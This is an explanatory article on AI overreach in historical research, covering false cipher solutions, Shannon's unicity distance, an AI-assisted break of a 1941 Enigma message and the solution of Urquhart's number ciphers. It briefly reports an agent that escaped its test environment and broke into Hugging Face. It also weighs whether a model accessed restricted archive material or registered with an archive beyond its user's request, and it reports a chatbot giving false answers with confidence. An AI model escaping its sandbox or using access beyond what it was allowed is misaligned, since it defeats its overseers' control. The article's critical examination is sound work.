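# Overreach in AI-assisted historical research

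## What counts as a solvable historical problem, and how a solution can be false

AI-assisted historical research is the use of AI models to find, read and interpret evidence about the past. At first historians used the models mostly to transcribe or translate documents. In 2026 some historians began giving them whole unsolved problems, such as an old cipher or an unsigned work. The models worked as agents, searching the web and writing their own programs, often for hours without help, and returned solutions. The worry is that a model might overreach by claiming more than its evidence supports, forcing a solution where there is none, or searching in places where its user never meant it to go.

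The historian Benjamin Breen wrote in *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (September 2026) that current models are "maniacally determined" once they have a problem that looks solvable to them with the available data and methods. He said they push the search as far as they can, often in ways that human experts find hard to trace. His example was a German Enigma message from 1941 that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had just broken. Breen is enthusiastic about this kind of work and wants AI labs to fund it. But this persistence could produce more true answers, more false ones that look true, or both.

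### Conditions for a tractable problem

Breen gives five conditions under which he expects the models to help. Experts in the field should already have posed the problem. The data should be digitised and accessible. The work should suit what current models do unusually well, such as reasoning across languages, advanced mathematics, and long searches through large datasets or neighbouring subfields. Writing custom code should help the solver make progress. Most important, in his view, someone must be able to prove or disprove a proposed answer. He thinks this last condition is a key reason reasoning models have "run rampant in mathematics" and not in the humanities.

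That leaves a fairly narrow set of problems. Codebreaking is the obvious example. Another is tracing a text through its translations and adaptations. Breen used GPT-6 Astra to trace a Latin passage by Isaac Newton to its source, a French work on alchemy that Newton had translated loosely. He also hopes for links between findings that specialists have reported in separate subfields but nobody has yet put together. The Newton claim only partly meets his last condition. Anyone can compare the Latin with the French, but it is much harder to establish that no scholar had made the identification before, and Breen writes only that this "seems" to be so.

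In *From enthusiasm to disappointment and back again*, an essay from the history institute of the Polish Academy of Sciences (IH PAN), Piotr Jaskulski points out that undigitised sources become "invisible" to generative AI, as do sources from countries that have digitised little. Suppose the only letter naming the author of an anonymous pamphlet sits unscanned in a parish archive. A model could search every online catalogue and return the best candidate in the scanned records, but that candidate could still be wrong.

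Historians disagree about how much of their work looks like Breen's list. In *The Implications of Fast History*, Humphries (2026) describes choosing an "obscure but bounded" problem to test a new model, namely who drew an unsigned sketchbook. Some readers objected that this was not representative of what historians do. Humphries replies that a museum curator had been working on the same question for years, so it must be at least one type of historical work. He also grants that what happened in mathematics and software, which he calls more deterministic, is not guaranteed to happen in the humanities.

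### Persistence and overreach

Persistence means continuing to search, and trying new approaches, after earlier ones have failed. Overreach means claiming more than the evidence supports, or going beyond what the user allowed in the search. Either can occur without the other. For example, a model that discards ten thousand wrong keys and then finds one that turns a long coded letter into fluent French has been very persistent but has not overreached.

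An answer can also overreach when it rests on hardly any searching. The historian Lorna Waddington (2026), in *The Presence of Absence*, asked ChatGPT about the publication date of *Der Giftpilz*, an antisemitic German children's book of 1938. The first answer named Julius Streicher as the author, but he was the publisher of the book, which Ernst Hiemer wrote. In the same session ChatGPT pointed her to an entry about the book in Joseph Goebbels's diary, which she looked up and found. In a later session the answer was that Goebbels had never mentioned the book. ChatGPT gave all these answers with what Waddington calls "identical confidence", and she caught the errors only because she already knew the material.

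Her wrong author is a false solution, the plainest form of overreach. The denial about Goebbels is also false, but it would have been a poor answer even if true, because it is stronger than its evidence. A model that has found no diary entry has grounds to report that it found none, but "He never mentioned it" is a statement about the whole diary.

A search can also go beyond what the user intended, even though its answer may be correct. Breen compared this to an incident in July 2026, when an agent running on OpenAI models pursued a cybersecurity test so aggressively that it escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models and datasets (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack*). The equivalent in historical research would presumably be less serious, such as accessing scans that an archive keeps restricted.

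A model may also reach a solution by a process that nobody can reconstruct. Frode Weierud (2026), in *The MVUEH Break*, confirmed the solution of the 1941 message and wrote that he and others were still working through the model's logs, which record its steps, searches and programs. The logs contain correct reference numbers for archive files, and Weierud could not tell where the model had found them. This does little harm to a cipher solution, since anyone who has the key can decipher the message again. It is much worse for an attribution, where the trail of documents is the argument and a reader who cannot follow it has nothing to check.

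### A small cipher with two readings

Ciphers are the one corner of history where the danger of a false solution has a formula, and the formula needs a few terms. Take the message MEET THE KING AT TEN. This readable text is the plaintext. In a simple substitution cipher the sender replaces each letter of the alphabet with another, always the same one: here M becomes Q, E becomes X, T becomes L, and so on. The full list of replacements is the key. Applying it gives the coded form, the ciphertext:

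QXXL LBX RDWF ZL LXW

A codebreaker without the key might guess that the message contains the word KING. A guessed word like this is called a crib. KING has four different letters, so it must be RDWF and not QXXL, which repeats X. This gives four letters of the key and shows that the last word ends in N. E and T are then natural guesses for X and L, and the remaining letters can be worked out from there.

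FOOT TWO KING AT TON also fits, because it keeps to one fixed replacement per letter, contains the crib, and consists entirely of English words. A sensible reader rejects it as meaningless, but a reader who expected a note about weights and measures might persuade himself that it is right. *Revisiting the Unicity Distance through a Channel Transmission Perspective* (2024) defines a spurious key as an incorrect key that also yields a meaningful decryption. A spurious solution is the decryption that such a key yields.

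Long searches produce false matches by chance. If a wrong setting has a one-in-a-million chance of producing something that looks right, a solver who tries a hundred settings will almost certainly see no false match, but one who tries ten million should expect about ten. Nobody can try ten million settings with pencil and paper, but a program can.

Free choices are decisions that a solver can adjust until a result appears, such as whether to skip the first letter, allow misspellings, read the text backwards, or assume that it is in Latin. They add to the number of tries without looking like tries. Each yes-or-no choice doubles the number of versions of the method, so ten such choices produce 1,024.

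### Unicity distance

Claude Shannon, in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949), calculated how much ciphertext is needed to rule out false readings. The amount depends on two quantities.

When all keys are equally likely, the entropy of the key, H(K), is the base-2 logarithm of the number of keys, in bits. Simple substitution has 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 keys, about 4 × 10²⁶, so H(K) is about 88 bits.

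The redundancy of the language, D, measures how predictable its text is. A letter drawn at random from an alphabet of 26 carries 4.7 bits of information. English is so regular (a U follows nearly every Q) that a letter of real text carries only about 1.5 bits. D is the difference, roughly 3.2 bits per letter.

A random string of n letters has a chance of about 2^(−nD) of passing for English. If each wrong key turns the ciphertext into what is in effect a random string, then multiplying that chance by the number of keys, 2^H(K), gives

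expected number of spurious keys ≈ 2^(H(K) − nD)

This falls to about one when nD equals H(K). The length at which that happens is the unicity distance:

U = H(K) / D

For simple substitution, as Pommerening, in *Theoretical Security*, calculates, U is 88.4 / 3.2, or about 28 letters. The number of spurious keys drops very steeply around that point:

| Letters of ciphertext | Expected spurious keys |
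|---|---|
| 10 | about 10¹⁷ |
| 20 | about 22 million |
| 25 | about 340 |
| 28 | about 0.4 |
| 30 | about 0.005 |
| 40 | about 10⁻¹² |

Shannon found that this held in practice. With 30 letters of ciphertext, a simple substitution cipher nearly always had only one solution, but with 20 it was usually easy to find several.

The exact figure deserves less trust than the steepness. The University of Miami's *Unicity Distance*, a page of course notes, gives 25 letters for the same cipher, and treats the result as a lower bound on the text a codebreaker needs. Shannon used a smaller redundancy, about 2.3 bits per letter, and still arrived at 27, because he allowed for the fact that a short message does not use the whole key. (The message about the king uses nine letters of the alphabet. The other seventeen replacements can go in any order without changing the reading, and the table counts every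 one of those orders as a separate key. So for short texts it badly overstates the number of *different* readings.)

The formula works poorly for very short texts. A shift cipher moves every letter the same number of places along the alphabet, so it has only 26 keys, and Pommerening gets a unicity distance of 1.5 letters for it. Shannon calculated the probabilities for an actual example and needed five letters to determine the reading. After four letters, two readings were left, and the true one was less probable, at 37 percent.

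Something similar happened with a real 27-letter German army message of 8 July 1941. In *Modern Breaking of Enigma Ciphertexts*, Ostwald and Weierud (2017) studied army messages from the Enigma, the German forces' cipher machine in the Second World War. They put the entropy of its key at about 72 bits and the redundancy of the army's German at about 3.1, for a unicity distance of around 23 letters. Their program found the message's true plaintext and then overwrote it, because spurious solutions scored higher on its measure, which rates a text by its three-letter sequences. They propose adding a stage that looks for words this army group often used.

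So four letters past the unicity distance was not enough, at least for a program with a crude model of German. This is consistent with Shannon's own rule. He would trust a solution when the material is considerably longer than the unicity distance, and he called a solution "highly suspicious" when the material is about the same length or shorter.

### What free choices cost

Trying every key within a fixed method does not weaken a solution. Shannon's calculation assumes the codebreaker has unlimited time, so it counts every key whether or not anyone tries it. A solution is weaker if the codebreaker widened the method during the search.

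Shannon dealt with one such case, in which the codebreaker does not know what type of cipher the sender used. The type should then count as part of the key. Choosing among a thousand possible systems adds about ten bits to H(K), which three more letters of ciphertext offset. An agent that tries a thousand kinds of cipher on a 200-letter message therefore gives up almost none of its evidence.

Choices that the solver makes afresh at every letter have a different effect. If a method leaves c bits of choice per letter, the expected number of spurious solutions becomes about 2^(H(K) + nc − nD), and the unicity distance becomes H(K) / (D − c). If the solver may pick between two readings of each letter, c is 1, and the unicity distance for simple substitution rises from 28 letters to 40. With ten permitted readings, c is 3.3, which is more than D, so the expected number of spurious solutions grows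 with every letter, and no length of ciphertext will single out the true one.

The history of codebreaking has many false solutions. Shannon mentions clever analysts whose process was so complex, or whose material was so meagre, that others asked whether they had "read a solution" into the cryptogram. One of his examples is the Bacon–Shakespeare ciphers, messages that enthusiasts found in Shakespeare's works and took as proof of Francis Bacon's authorship. Those enthusiasts were persistent, and an AI agent can persist for as long as it is run, so readers of its solution should ask how many choices the method left open and whether the write-up reports them.

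### Questions without a formula

To calculate anything like H(K) for the author of the anonymous pamphlet, a historian would need a complete list of the people who could have written it, and the real author may have left no other trace. For D, the historian would need to know how often a wrong author matches the evidence by chance. That depends on which features of style the historian chose to compare, and the historian may well have chosen them after looking at the text. The historian also can't get more text from the pamphlet, whereas a codebreaker can hope to intercept more letters.

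Questions of motive are harder still. A minister who resigns on grounds of health may be ill, may want to escape a scandal, or both. The sender of an enciphered message used one particular key, but a minister can have two motives at once, so it is unclear what a unique solution would be.

Rough probabilities can stand in for the missing counts only if there is enough evidence to outweigh the errors in them. Shannon's method starts from prior probabilities, the odds that a solver gives to each message and key before looking at the ciphertext. He remarked that for an intercepted message between Martian invaders, these would probably be too uncertain to mean anything. Bad priors matter little for ordinary ciphers because the evidence favors one solution so heavily. If the starting odds are wrong by a factor of a thousand, the error is ten bits, and again about three letters of ciphertext make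 up for it. An attribution that rests on a handful of similar phrases has no such surplus of evidence, so the same error can reverse the conclusion.

Hitchcock (2026), in *History is a human craft*, considers this openness part of the discipline and holds that no historical interpretation is so durable that it should be immune to change. Many historical claims are firmer than interpretations. A signed contract can settle who built a house about as well as a key settles a cipher. But unless the contract survives and someone finds it, there is no test that a model's fluent case for the most likely builder could clearly fail. Jaskulski, in the IH PAN essay, would limit models to partial tasks, such as transcribing documents and identifying the names in them, and leave the synthesis and the judgement of reliability to people. The historians who gave models whole problems in 2026 had already abandoned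 that division of labour.

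## The Enigma message of 10 July 1941

In September 2026 a developer named Carter Leffer asked GPT-6 Astra to try to break any of the unsolved Enigma messages on the website Crypto Cellar Research. He did not tell it which message to try or how. Within two days the model had a key to the message of 10 July 1941, which codebreakers had been trying to break since 2005. On 15 September Leffer asked Frode Weierud, the retired electrical engineer who runs the site, to check the key, and Weierud saw at once that it was correct.

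Breen had this break in mind when he wrote about searches that experts find hard to trace, so both the answer and how it was reached need examining.

### How the army Enigma worked

The Enigma looked like a typewriter with a panel of lamps. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard, three wheels with scrambled wiring, and a reflector. The reflector sent it back through the wheels and the plugboard by another path to light a lamp that showed the cipher letter. At least one wheel turned at every keypress, which changed how each letter was enciphered. To decipher, the receiver set up a machine in the same way and typed in the ciphertext. Because of the reflector, no letter could encipher to itself.

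A printed key sheet fixed three settings for each day. The wheel order was which three of the five wheels to use, and in what sequence. The ring setting turned the lettered ring on each wheel relative to the wiring inside, which also shifted the point at which that wheel advanced its neighbour. The plugboard had ten cables, each swapping two letters.

The sender chose the starting position of the wheels for each message and sent it, enciphered, in the header. Codebreakers name these messages after their first five letters, which are not part of the ciphertext. The header of MVUEH includes the groups GTA and KCI. A receiver with the right daily key set the wheels to GTA, typed KCI, and read off RWD. He then turned the wheels to RWD and typed in the message.

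Multiplying the choices gives the size of the key:

| Setting | Choices | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel order | 60 | 5.9 |
| Starting position | 16,900 | 14.0 |
| Rings of the middle and right-hand wheels | 676 | 9.4 |
| Plugboard | 150,738,274,937,250 | 47.1 |
| Whole key | about 10²³ | about 76 |

Ostwald and Weierud got 72 bits by leaving out the middle ring, which matters only if the left-hand wheel moves during the message. That seldom happens in a short message, but it did in MVUEH, so 76 bits is the fairer figure here. With their estimate of 3.1 bits of redundancy per letter, the unicity distance is about 25 letters, and MVUEH has 82.

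Leffer's case study of the break, *MVUEH* (2026), gives a smaller number, about 159 quintillion daily settings (67 bits). It assumes the header is reliable, in which case each daily key allows only one starting position.

### From an open instruction to a key

*Overview of still unbroken 1941 Messages* (Sullivan, Ostwald and Weierud, 2026) listed fourteen messages at the end of July. The model went through the messages on the site and chose MVUEH as the most promising. *MVUEH* gives sensible reasons for the choice: a second copy existed, the header had survived, and codebreakers had already recovered keys and read related messages from around the same time.

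The model also soon identified a possible link with the next message in the receiving station's list, SIPVX. Alex Shovkoplyas had broken SIPVX in June 2017 and found that its key had the day's wheel order but different rings and plugs. Weierud and his colleagues tried that key on MVUEH without success. But consecutive messages might still have similar contents, and the sender of SIPVX had written the place name Rosenow twice in a row. After trying many other approaches, the model settled on ROSENOWROSENOW as its crib.

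To use the crib it wrote an Enigma simulator and a Bombe, in Python and C++. The original Bombe was an electromechanical machine that Alan Turing and Gordon Welchman helped to develop at Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre. It spared the codebreakers from searching through the plugboard settings. Write p for the plugboard, which swaps letters in pairs, and Wᵢ for the effect of the wheels and reflector at the i-th letter. The machine turns a plaintext letter Pᵢ into the cipher letter

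Cᵢ = p(Wᵢ(p(Pᵢ)))

Swapping twice changes nothing, so applying p to both sides gives

p(Cᵢ) = Wᵢ(p(Pᵢ))

Suppose the codebreaker guesses that a cable joined R, the first letter of the crib, to A. For any wheel setting Wᵢ is known, so the equation gives the plug partner of the cipher letter under the R. If that letter occurs again in the crib or in the ciphertext beneath it, the equation there gives another partner, and so on. A wrong guess usually leads to a contradiction, such as R having both A and K as partners. If all 26 guesses for R fail, the wheel setting is impossible, and the program moves on without having tried a complete plugboard. A doubled name suits this method well because every letter in it occurs at least twice, and in ROSENOWROSENOW the O occurs four times.

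The search ended with wheels II, V and III from left to right, rings at H, M and F, and the starting position RWD. In the plaintext the sender asks for his route of march, gives his position as Rosenow, and wants an immediate reply by radio. The signature seems to be Waschbusch.

### Why earlier attempts may have failed

Breaking one message normally makes it possible to read all the others that a network sent on the same day. This did not work for MVUEH, because its key is completely different from the other two known for 10 July, which both have the wheel order V, I, II. Sullivan and colleagues had already noted in their July list that the message was probably on a different key, so they knew they would have to break it separately.

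The standard way to break a single message without a crib is hillclimbing. The program tries each wheel setting with an empty plugboard, then adds one cable at a time and keeps it if the output looks more like German. Ostwald and Weierud calculated that even at the right wheel setting, an empty plugboard yields only about 10 percent correct letters, while 71 percent are effectively random. Trying every plugboard instead was impractical, because it would have taken their computer about half a year for each of some 27 million wheel settings. The weak signal from an empty plugboard adds up over a long message, but chance variation can easily hide it in a short one.

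Copying errors weaken the signal further, and Weierud found after the break that the transcription of MVUEH contained several. A wrong letter garbles only one letter of the deciphered text, because the wheels turn the same way whichever key the operator presses. But the program scores three-letter sequences, so each wrong letter damages the three sequences that contain it.

The left-hand wheel also turned at the 72nd letter, which complicates a break. The turn follows from the recovered settings. Wheel III, on the right, starts at D and moves the middle wheel whenever it passes from V to W, which happens at letters 19, 45 and 71. Those three steps take the middle wheel, number V, from W to Z. It moves the left-hand wheel when it leaves Z, at letter 72. The left-hand wheel turns only once in 650 letters, so a message of 82 letters has about a one-in-eight chance of including a turn. A program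 that keeps this wheel fixed will get the last eleven letters wrong.

Weierud says only that the errors and the turnover "may have prevented an earlier break", but they help to explain why a crib worked where statistics had not. A Bombe uses only the letters under the crib, so errors elsewhere in the message and a turnover near the end do not affect it.

The evidence had also improved shortly before the model saw it. In July 2026 researchers found several collections of radio messages in the Bundesarchiv, Germany's federal archive, including outgoing copies from the supply command of the SS-Totenkopf division. Weierud added these to his site with the label NF. The second copy of MVUEH has that label, so it had apparently been available for about two months. Crypto Cellar Research's *German Army Enigma Messages* describes how a newly found copy helped codebreakers break another message, ALQFI,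 from August 1941. Attempts to break it had failed for years, but the new copy had a significantly different ciphertext, and codebreakers used it to break the message on 14 July, without any reported help from AI.

So the achievement does not seem to depend on a new idea in cryptanalysis. By 2017, Ostwald and Weierud had their own simulated Bombe, which used the crib SIEGFRIEDSIEGFRIED to recover the plugboard for another message within seconds. The text of SIPVX had also been known since that year. It is unclear whether anyone had tried ROSENOW on MVUEH in the meantime. The model picked a good target, combined what was already known, wrote the tools and completed the search in two days.

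### Testing the key

Weierud writes that once he had the details it was "immediately clear" that Leffer had the right key and plaintext. He compared the text with SIPVX and found the two almost identical. SIPVX is twelve letters longer. He attributes the difference to a missing letter in MVUEH (BTTE for BITTE, "please") and to the signature, which occurs twice in SIPVX.

The crib's appearance in the decrypt is not evidence that the key is right. The model took ROSENOWROSENOW from SIPVX and searched for a key that would produce it, so it would be circular to count the crib as a resemblance to SIPVX. Wrong keys could also produce the crib by chance. There are about 10²³ keys and 26¹⁴, or about 6 × 10¹⁹, possible strings of fourteen letters, so some 1,600 wrong keys would produce ROSENOWROSENOW at any given place in the message. The crib could start at 69 places, which raises the number to about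 110,000.

The proof rests on the other 68 letters, so it holds even if a sceptic gives the crib no weight. Those letters have about 68 × 3.1 = 211 bits of redundancy, against 76 bits of key, so the expected number of wrong keys that would turn them into army German is about 2^(76 − 211), or 10⁻⁴⁰. The many failed approaches before the ROSENOW search hardly change this. Allowing for a million methods would subtract only 20 bits from the 135-bit difference, and allowing for the choice among fourteen messages would subtract fewer than four.

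The resemblance to SIPVX is strong evidence in favour of the key. Shovkoplyas had recovered the text of SIPVX nine years earlier, so nobody could adjust it to fit. An Enigma key is also much less flexible than a comparison of writing styles. Producing 68 letters of the solver's choosing would take about 320 bits of freedom, and the key has 76.

But the solver did have some freedom in reading the ciphertext. The two surviving copies, a published transcription of the received message and a faint handwritten form from the sending side, disagree in places. If a solver settles a doubtful letter by picking whichever reading gives better German, that letter no longer counts as evidence. Suppose, generously, that the solver could pick any ten of the 68 letters and change each one at will. There are about 2³⁸ ways to pick the letters and 2⁴⁷ ways to change them, which makes 85 bits of freedom in all.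 That would still leave about 50 bits to spare, or less than one chance in a hundred trillion of a false solution. *MVUEH* marks the uncertain letters, calls the reading of the signature tentative, and notes that the spelling and punctuation are editorial.

The header provides another check. With the recovered daily key and the wheels at GTA, the letters KCI decipher to RWD, the position where the body of the message starts. The body does not determine the ring setting of the left-hand wheel, so a solver could have chosen that setting to make the header fit, but even then a wrong key would pass this test only about once in 676 times.

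So the main claim is not an overreach, and Leffer makes no grand statements about it in his write-up. He says there that this was not the original breaking of Enigma and that he is not claiming a breakthrough for the whole collection.

### The model's log

The key proves that the reading is correct, but it doesn't show how the model found it or how much help the model had. Weierud's statement that GPT-6 Astra did it "entirely on its own" rests on the logs and on Leffer's account of his instructions.

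Weierud has published one extract, in which the model reports that it had traced the received messages to a "private collection" and had found volumes of radio messages in the Bundesarchiv, including two with the file numbers RS 3-3/20a and RS 3-3/63b. It reports that it had inspected catalogue records but had not located an image of the received copy of MVUEH, and that the archive's viewer had not yet displayed the relevant scans. The extract ends with "No correspondence has been sent."

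Weierud could not account for these correct file numbers. They are not on his site, and he had spent several weeks researching the files himself. He does not know what the private collection is or whether the model accessed the digitised files, but he thinks the model behaved like "a very professional cryptanalyst and archive researcher" and did in two days what would take a person weeks or months. Breen's worry about traceability may still be fair, since even good archive research can be poorly documented.

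A more ordinary reason for the difficulty, though, is that the expert who tried to reconstruct the search, Weierud, did not have all the logs. After *GPT-6 Astra Breaks an Old Enigma Message* (Schneier, 2026) quoted his account on Schneier's security blog, a reader asked why nobody could tell where the file numbers came from, since that ought to be in the logs. Weierud replied in the comments that only Leffer had all of them. So this case does not yet show that the model's search was too long or too strange for an expert to reconstruct.

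The extract suggests an ordinary source for the numbers. Weierud's site had carried a note about the new finds in the Bundesarchiv since July, and Weierud thinks the model discovered the note. The model could then have gone to the archive's catalogue, where a record for a volume would normally include its file number. The phrase about a private collection may mean only that the paper originals of the received messages are privately owned. It does not indicate that the model gained unauthorized access to anything.

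Weierud has considered other ways the model could have obtained the documents. Begeek's *Enigma* (2026) reports two of his guesses, that another researcher had put them online or that the model had searched the German government's public archives. In his comment on Schneier's blog, he added that it might have registered with the Bundesarchiv as a researcher, though he was not sure the archive would register a chatbot. That would be a different kind of overreach from a false solution, because opening an account with a public institution goes well beyond Leffer's request to break a message. There is no evidence that the model registered, and the statement that the viewer had not shown the scans counts somewhat against it.

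If the entry is accurate, the model had consulted catalogues but had not seen the scans it was looking for or written to anyone. The entry is the model's own summary, though, and a timed list of the pages it opened would be better evidence. Such a list would also show whether the model looked for these volumes before or after it had the key. Weierud doubts that the files mattered to the break, and the handwritten copy used for the reconstruction was on his own site.

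### A second break, and the messages that remain

The news prompted another attempt within days. On 20 September Jack Willis, a cryptanalyst working with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5, broke FMNGI, a message of 31 July 1941. According to Begeek, Willis guided the model much more closely than Leffer had guided his. The crib was XHARTJENSTEINX, the signature of an officer whose name appears in many of these messages, with an X on each side because operators used that letter to separate phrases.

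FMNGI has 58 letters of ciphertext. The crib again takes up fourteen, which leaves 44 to test the key. These have about 136 bits of redundancy, 60 more than the key, so a false solution is still extremely improbable if the ciphertext is sound. But if a solver could freely change any ten of the 44 letters, that would use up the 60 bits, while MVUEH has enough redundancy to allow the same number of changes. The number of letters the solver corrected therefore matters more for FMNGI.

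Published counts of the remaining messages differ. Actu Alt Plus' *Enigma* (2026) gave twelve on 23 September. Four days later Begeek reported Weierud's own count of seven, plus one message whose plaintext is known but whose key is not. Weierud's count fits the July list of fourteen if six messages are excluded: MVUEH, FMNGI, ALGXZ (a message of 2 October 1941 that Crypto Cellar Research now marks as broken), and three messages of 30 September 1941 that may not be Enigma messages. That leaves eight, one of which, WEUWY, has the same text as a message that codebreakers have already read.

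A key for WEUWY would be convincing even though the solver would know every word in advance, because its 48 letters come to about 226 bits, far more than a wrong key could reproduce by luck. Six of the other seven have between 49 and 99 letters, enough to identify the right key if the copies are reasonably accurate.

The exception is LXACA, sent on 5 July 1941. Its length of 20 letters is below the unicity distance, and even on the lower figure of 72 bits, about a thousand wrong keys should decrypt it into passable army German. Ostwald and Weierud found most messages of 20 to 30 letters unbreakable. A model with Leffer's open instruction might sensibly leave LXACA alone, as GPT-6 Astra apparently did. But if a user insisted on an answer, a persistent search could well end with one of those wrong keys, and deciphering the message again with that key would not reveal the mistake.

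## Thomas Urquhart's number ciphers of 1652 and 1653

An Enigma key is one of a known number of machine settings. In a book cipher, the key is a printed text, and each number in the message points to a word or letter in it. Nobody can count all the texts a sender might have used, or all the ways of numbering their words, so a determined solver can more easily invent a key that works.

Sir Thomas Urquhart (1611–1660), a Scottish royalist best known for translating Rabelais, left two number ciphers. The Cyphral Octastich is in *The Jewel* (1652). The Cyphral Distich comes at the end of *Logopandecteision* (1653), in which he described a universal language he said he had devised. (A distich is a poem of two lines, an octastich one of eight.) Neither cipher had a known solution when Schmeh (2017) included them in *The top 50 unsolved encrypted messages*. On 31 August 2026 Vals AI, a company that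 tests AI models, announced that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.1 had solved the Distich and all but nine letters of the Octastich.

### The task Vals AI set

Jaff (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.1 Solves the Cyphral Distich*, describes spending several months trying to get AI models to solve an important unsolved cipher. No leading model Jaff tried other than Fable 5.1 produced a verified solution. Jaff let Fable 5.1 choose the cipher and encouraged it by telling it to look up its own best results online, especially in mathematics, and saying that a cipher should be easy by comparison.

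A prompt like this could easily lead to overreach. If success is assumed and the model can switch targets at will, it might keep going until something looks solved. But Jaff also told the model to avoid ciphers that already had solutions or could support many plausible answers, and to leave aside the very hardest ones, such as the last part of Kryptos, the coded sculpture at the CIA's headquarters. The limit on ambiguous ciphers is close to Breen's condition that an answer be checkable, and it excludes the targets most likely to yield a false solution.

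The model looked at several problems and dropped those where it was making no progress. It solved the Distich after 44 minutes, without intervention. Jaff thinks other models might have solved it too, and credits Fable 5.1 mainly with identifying this problem as unusually tractable.

The months of failure are harder to interpret because Jaff does not report how many false solutions the other models offered. That number would be better evidence about overreach than one success. It is also unclear whether the encouragement made any difference, since Jaff reports no run without it.

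### How the Distich works

The Distich consists of two lines of 32 numbers each. It immediately follows 32 short petitions, which Urquhart called Proquiritations. In *Logopandecteision*, Urquhart summed up this last part of the book as a suit to "the Supreme Authority" for relief from his creditors. In 1653 that meant the republican government that had replaced the monarchy.

Urquhart himself drew attention to the number of petitions, writing that "there can no number like that of two and thirty" be chosen. In a poem accompanying the cipher, he promised that an honest reader would find in it "his own heart's wishes". Many of the petitions end with words such as "is the desire" or "wish". Combining these clues, the model tried the petitions as the key.

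The rule is to take the i-th number in a line, go to the i-th petition, count that many words, and write down the first letter of the word. The second line starts again at the first petition. The first ten numbers work like this:

| Petition | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 5 | 3 | 27 | 38 | 32 | 14 | 21 | 8 | 66 | 8 |
| First letter | O | G | O | D | U | P | H | O | L | D |

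So the fifth word of the first petition begins with O, the third word of the second with G, the 27th word of the third with O, and the 38th word of the fourth with D. The first line reads O GOD UPHOLD KING CHARLS THE SECOND AND. The second line asks God to "make him the supreme ruler of this land". Urquhart had hidden a prayer for Charles at the end of a plea to the government that had driven Charles into exile.

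The rule also explains why the usual methods failed. Codebreakers normally begin by counting how often each symbol occurs, because a common symbol probably stands for a common letter. In the Distich, the number 5 occurs seven times and stands for O, N, S, M, O, T and H, while the number 3 occurs six times and stands for six different letters. The sequence 20, 20, 49, 20, 20 in the second line had puzzled a blog commenter called Davidsch, who took it for two double letters close together. It stands for the letters UPREM in SUPREME.

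Low numbers are the most common, especially in the Octastich, because Urquhart nearly always used the first word with the initial he needed and so seldom had to count far. The highest number in the Distich is 70, which stands for the K of KING, and few English words begin with K. Schmeh (2019), in *Revisited*, noticed that low numbers were the most common, but guessed that they stood for single letters and the high numbers for whole words, an arrangement known as a nomenclator.

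### Why 64 letters are enough

Once a solver has fixed the rule, they can adjust almost nothing, because each number leads to one word and each word has one first letter. But they are free to choose the rule, and could count letters instead of words, use pages or chapters instead of petitions, take last letters, or count backwards.

Even if the model had tried a trillion such rules, far more than it could have tried in 44 minutes, the expected number of false readings would be about 10⁻⁴⁶. Choosing among a trillion rules accounts for 40 bits, and the 64 letters have about 192 bits of redundancy, at 3 bits each, which gives 2^(40 − 192). The 3 bits are slightly below the usual 3.2 because the first letters of English words look a little more like English than random letters do.

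One letter comes out right only if the count treats the Latin expression *hinc inde* as a single word. Allowing for the choice of that place and that way of counting might subtract ten bits, which still leaves more than 140.

The calculation also leaves out the verse form. Both lines have ten syllables, and they rhyme, as the lines of a distich should. The royalist sentiment is weaker evidence, since any solver who knew Urquhart's politics might have hoped to find it.

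Human solvers had already made a false start on this cipher. In July 2019 a reader called Narga, commenting on Schmeh's post, used the numbers to pick letters from a Latin text below the Distich that begins PARVA PETO. The first eight letters spelled ARS TENET, which is good Latin. Another reader, Thomas, pointed out that the text has 70 letters and that the cipher's numbers go up to 70.

The rest made no sense. Thomas also tried numbering the Latin backwards, and switching direction after every five, seven, eight or ten numbers. Davidsch added a different amount to each number in a group of eight until words appeared. By December he had a spreadsheet of words to try and wanted a Latin expert to tell him which were best. With so many possible choices at every letter, further work could not have made the result convincing.

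The low numbers probably explain the promising start. Of the 64 numbers, 29 are nine or lower, so nearly half of the letters came from PARVA PETO. Almost any mixture of those letters looks a bit like Latin. Narga noticed that an English translation of the same text gave much more random results, and took this as a sign that the Latin might be right.

Jaff writes that earlier solvers "missed one easy clue", but at least one of them had seen part of it. In August 2019 Davidsch mentioned Urquhart's sentence about the number 32 and gave the page. He had just suggested subtracting values in the last 32 letters of the cipher, and he did not connect the number with the petitions.

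### The longer cipher

The Octastich has 285 numbers and works in almost the same way, with pages in place of petitions. The k-th number picks a word on page k of *The Jewel*, and the reader takes its first letter. The poem begins:

GREAT LORD, MANTAINE THAT REGAL FAMILIE
WHEREOF KING CHARLS THE SECOND IS THE HEAD

It continues with a request that he rule the English, Scots and Irish, and ends by calling him emperor, king, monarch and protector. The eight lines rhyme in the pattern ABABABCC. The name Charles is missing the same E as in the Distich.

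The last ten numbers give AMEN, SO BE IT. Urquhart called them a Decagram, and said in a verse below the cipher that he had gathered it from his "Exskybalorum", another name for *The Jewel*. In 2019 Davidsch took the Decagram to be a ten-letter word and tried the 842 candidates he found in the relevant part of the book. The verse ends with a joke about preferring "aphaeresified treason" to "prosthesized reason". Aphaeresis is the loss of the beginning of a word, which turns treason into reason, and prosthesis here means adding a letter at the front. The joke may have been another hint, since the solution also depends on taking the first letters off words.

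The model worked from the transcription of *The Jewel* in EEBO-TCP, a large digital collection of early English books. According to the model's report, which Jaff reproduces, 231 of 275 readable positions are exact hits, where the number leads to the first word on the page with the right initial. (Subtracting the nine unread letters from 285 gives 276, so one position is unaccounted for.) Numbers unrelated to the book would lead to a word with the right initial about 6 percent of the time, or fewer than twenty times.

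Urquhart's habit of using the first suitable word allows a further test, because it makes the numbers predictable as well as the letters. Letters that rarely begin words should have high numbers. In the third line of the poem, the two highest numbers, 139 and 114, stand for the Y of MAY and the U of SUPREME.

### Which repairs are justified

From position 159 to the end, every number leads to the page before the expected one. Allowing for this shift changes the rule after seeing the result, but it is a single change, and it makes the last 127 numbers readable. Specifying where the shift starts and how large it is takes about ten bits, while the letters it recovers have more than 300 bits of redundancy.

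The length of the book is another reason to accept the shift. *The Jewel* has 284 numbered pages, so without the shift the 285th number would have no page to refer to. With it, the last number falls on the last page.

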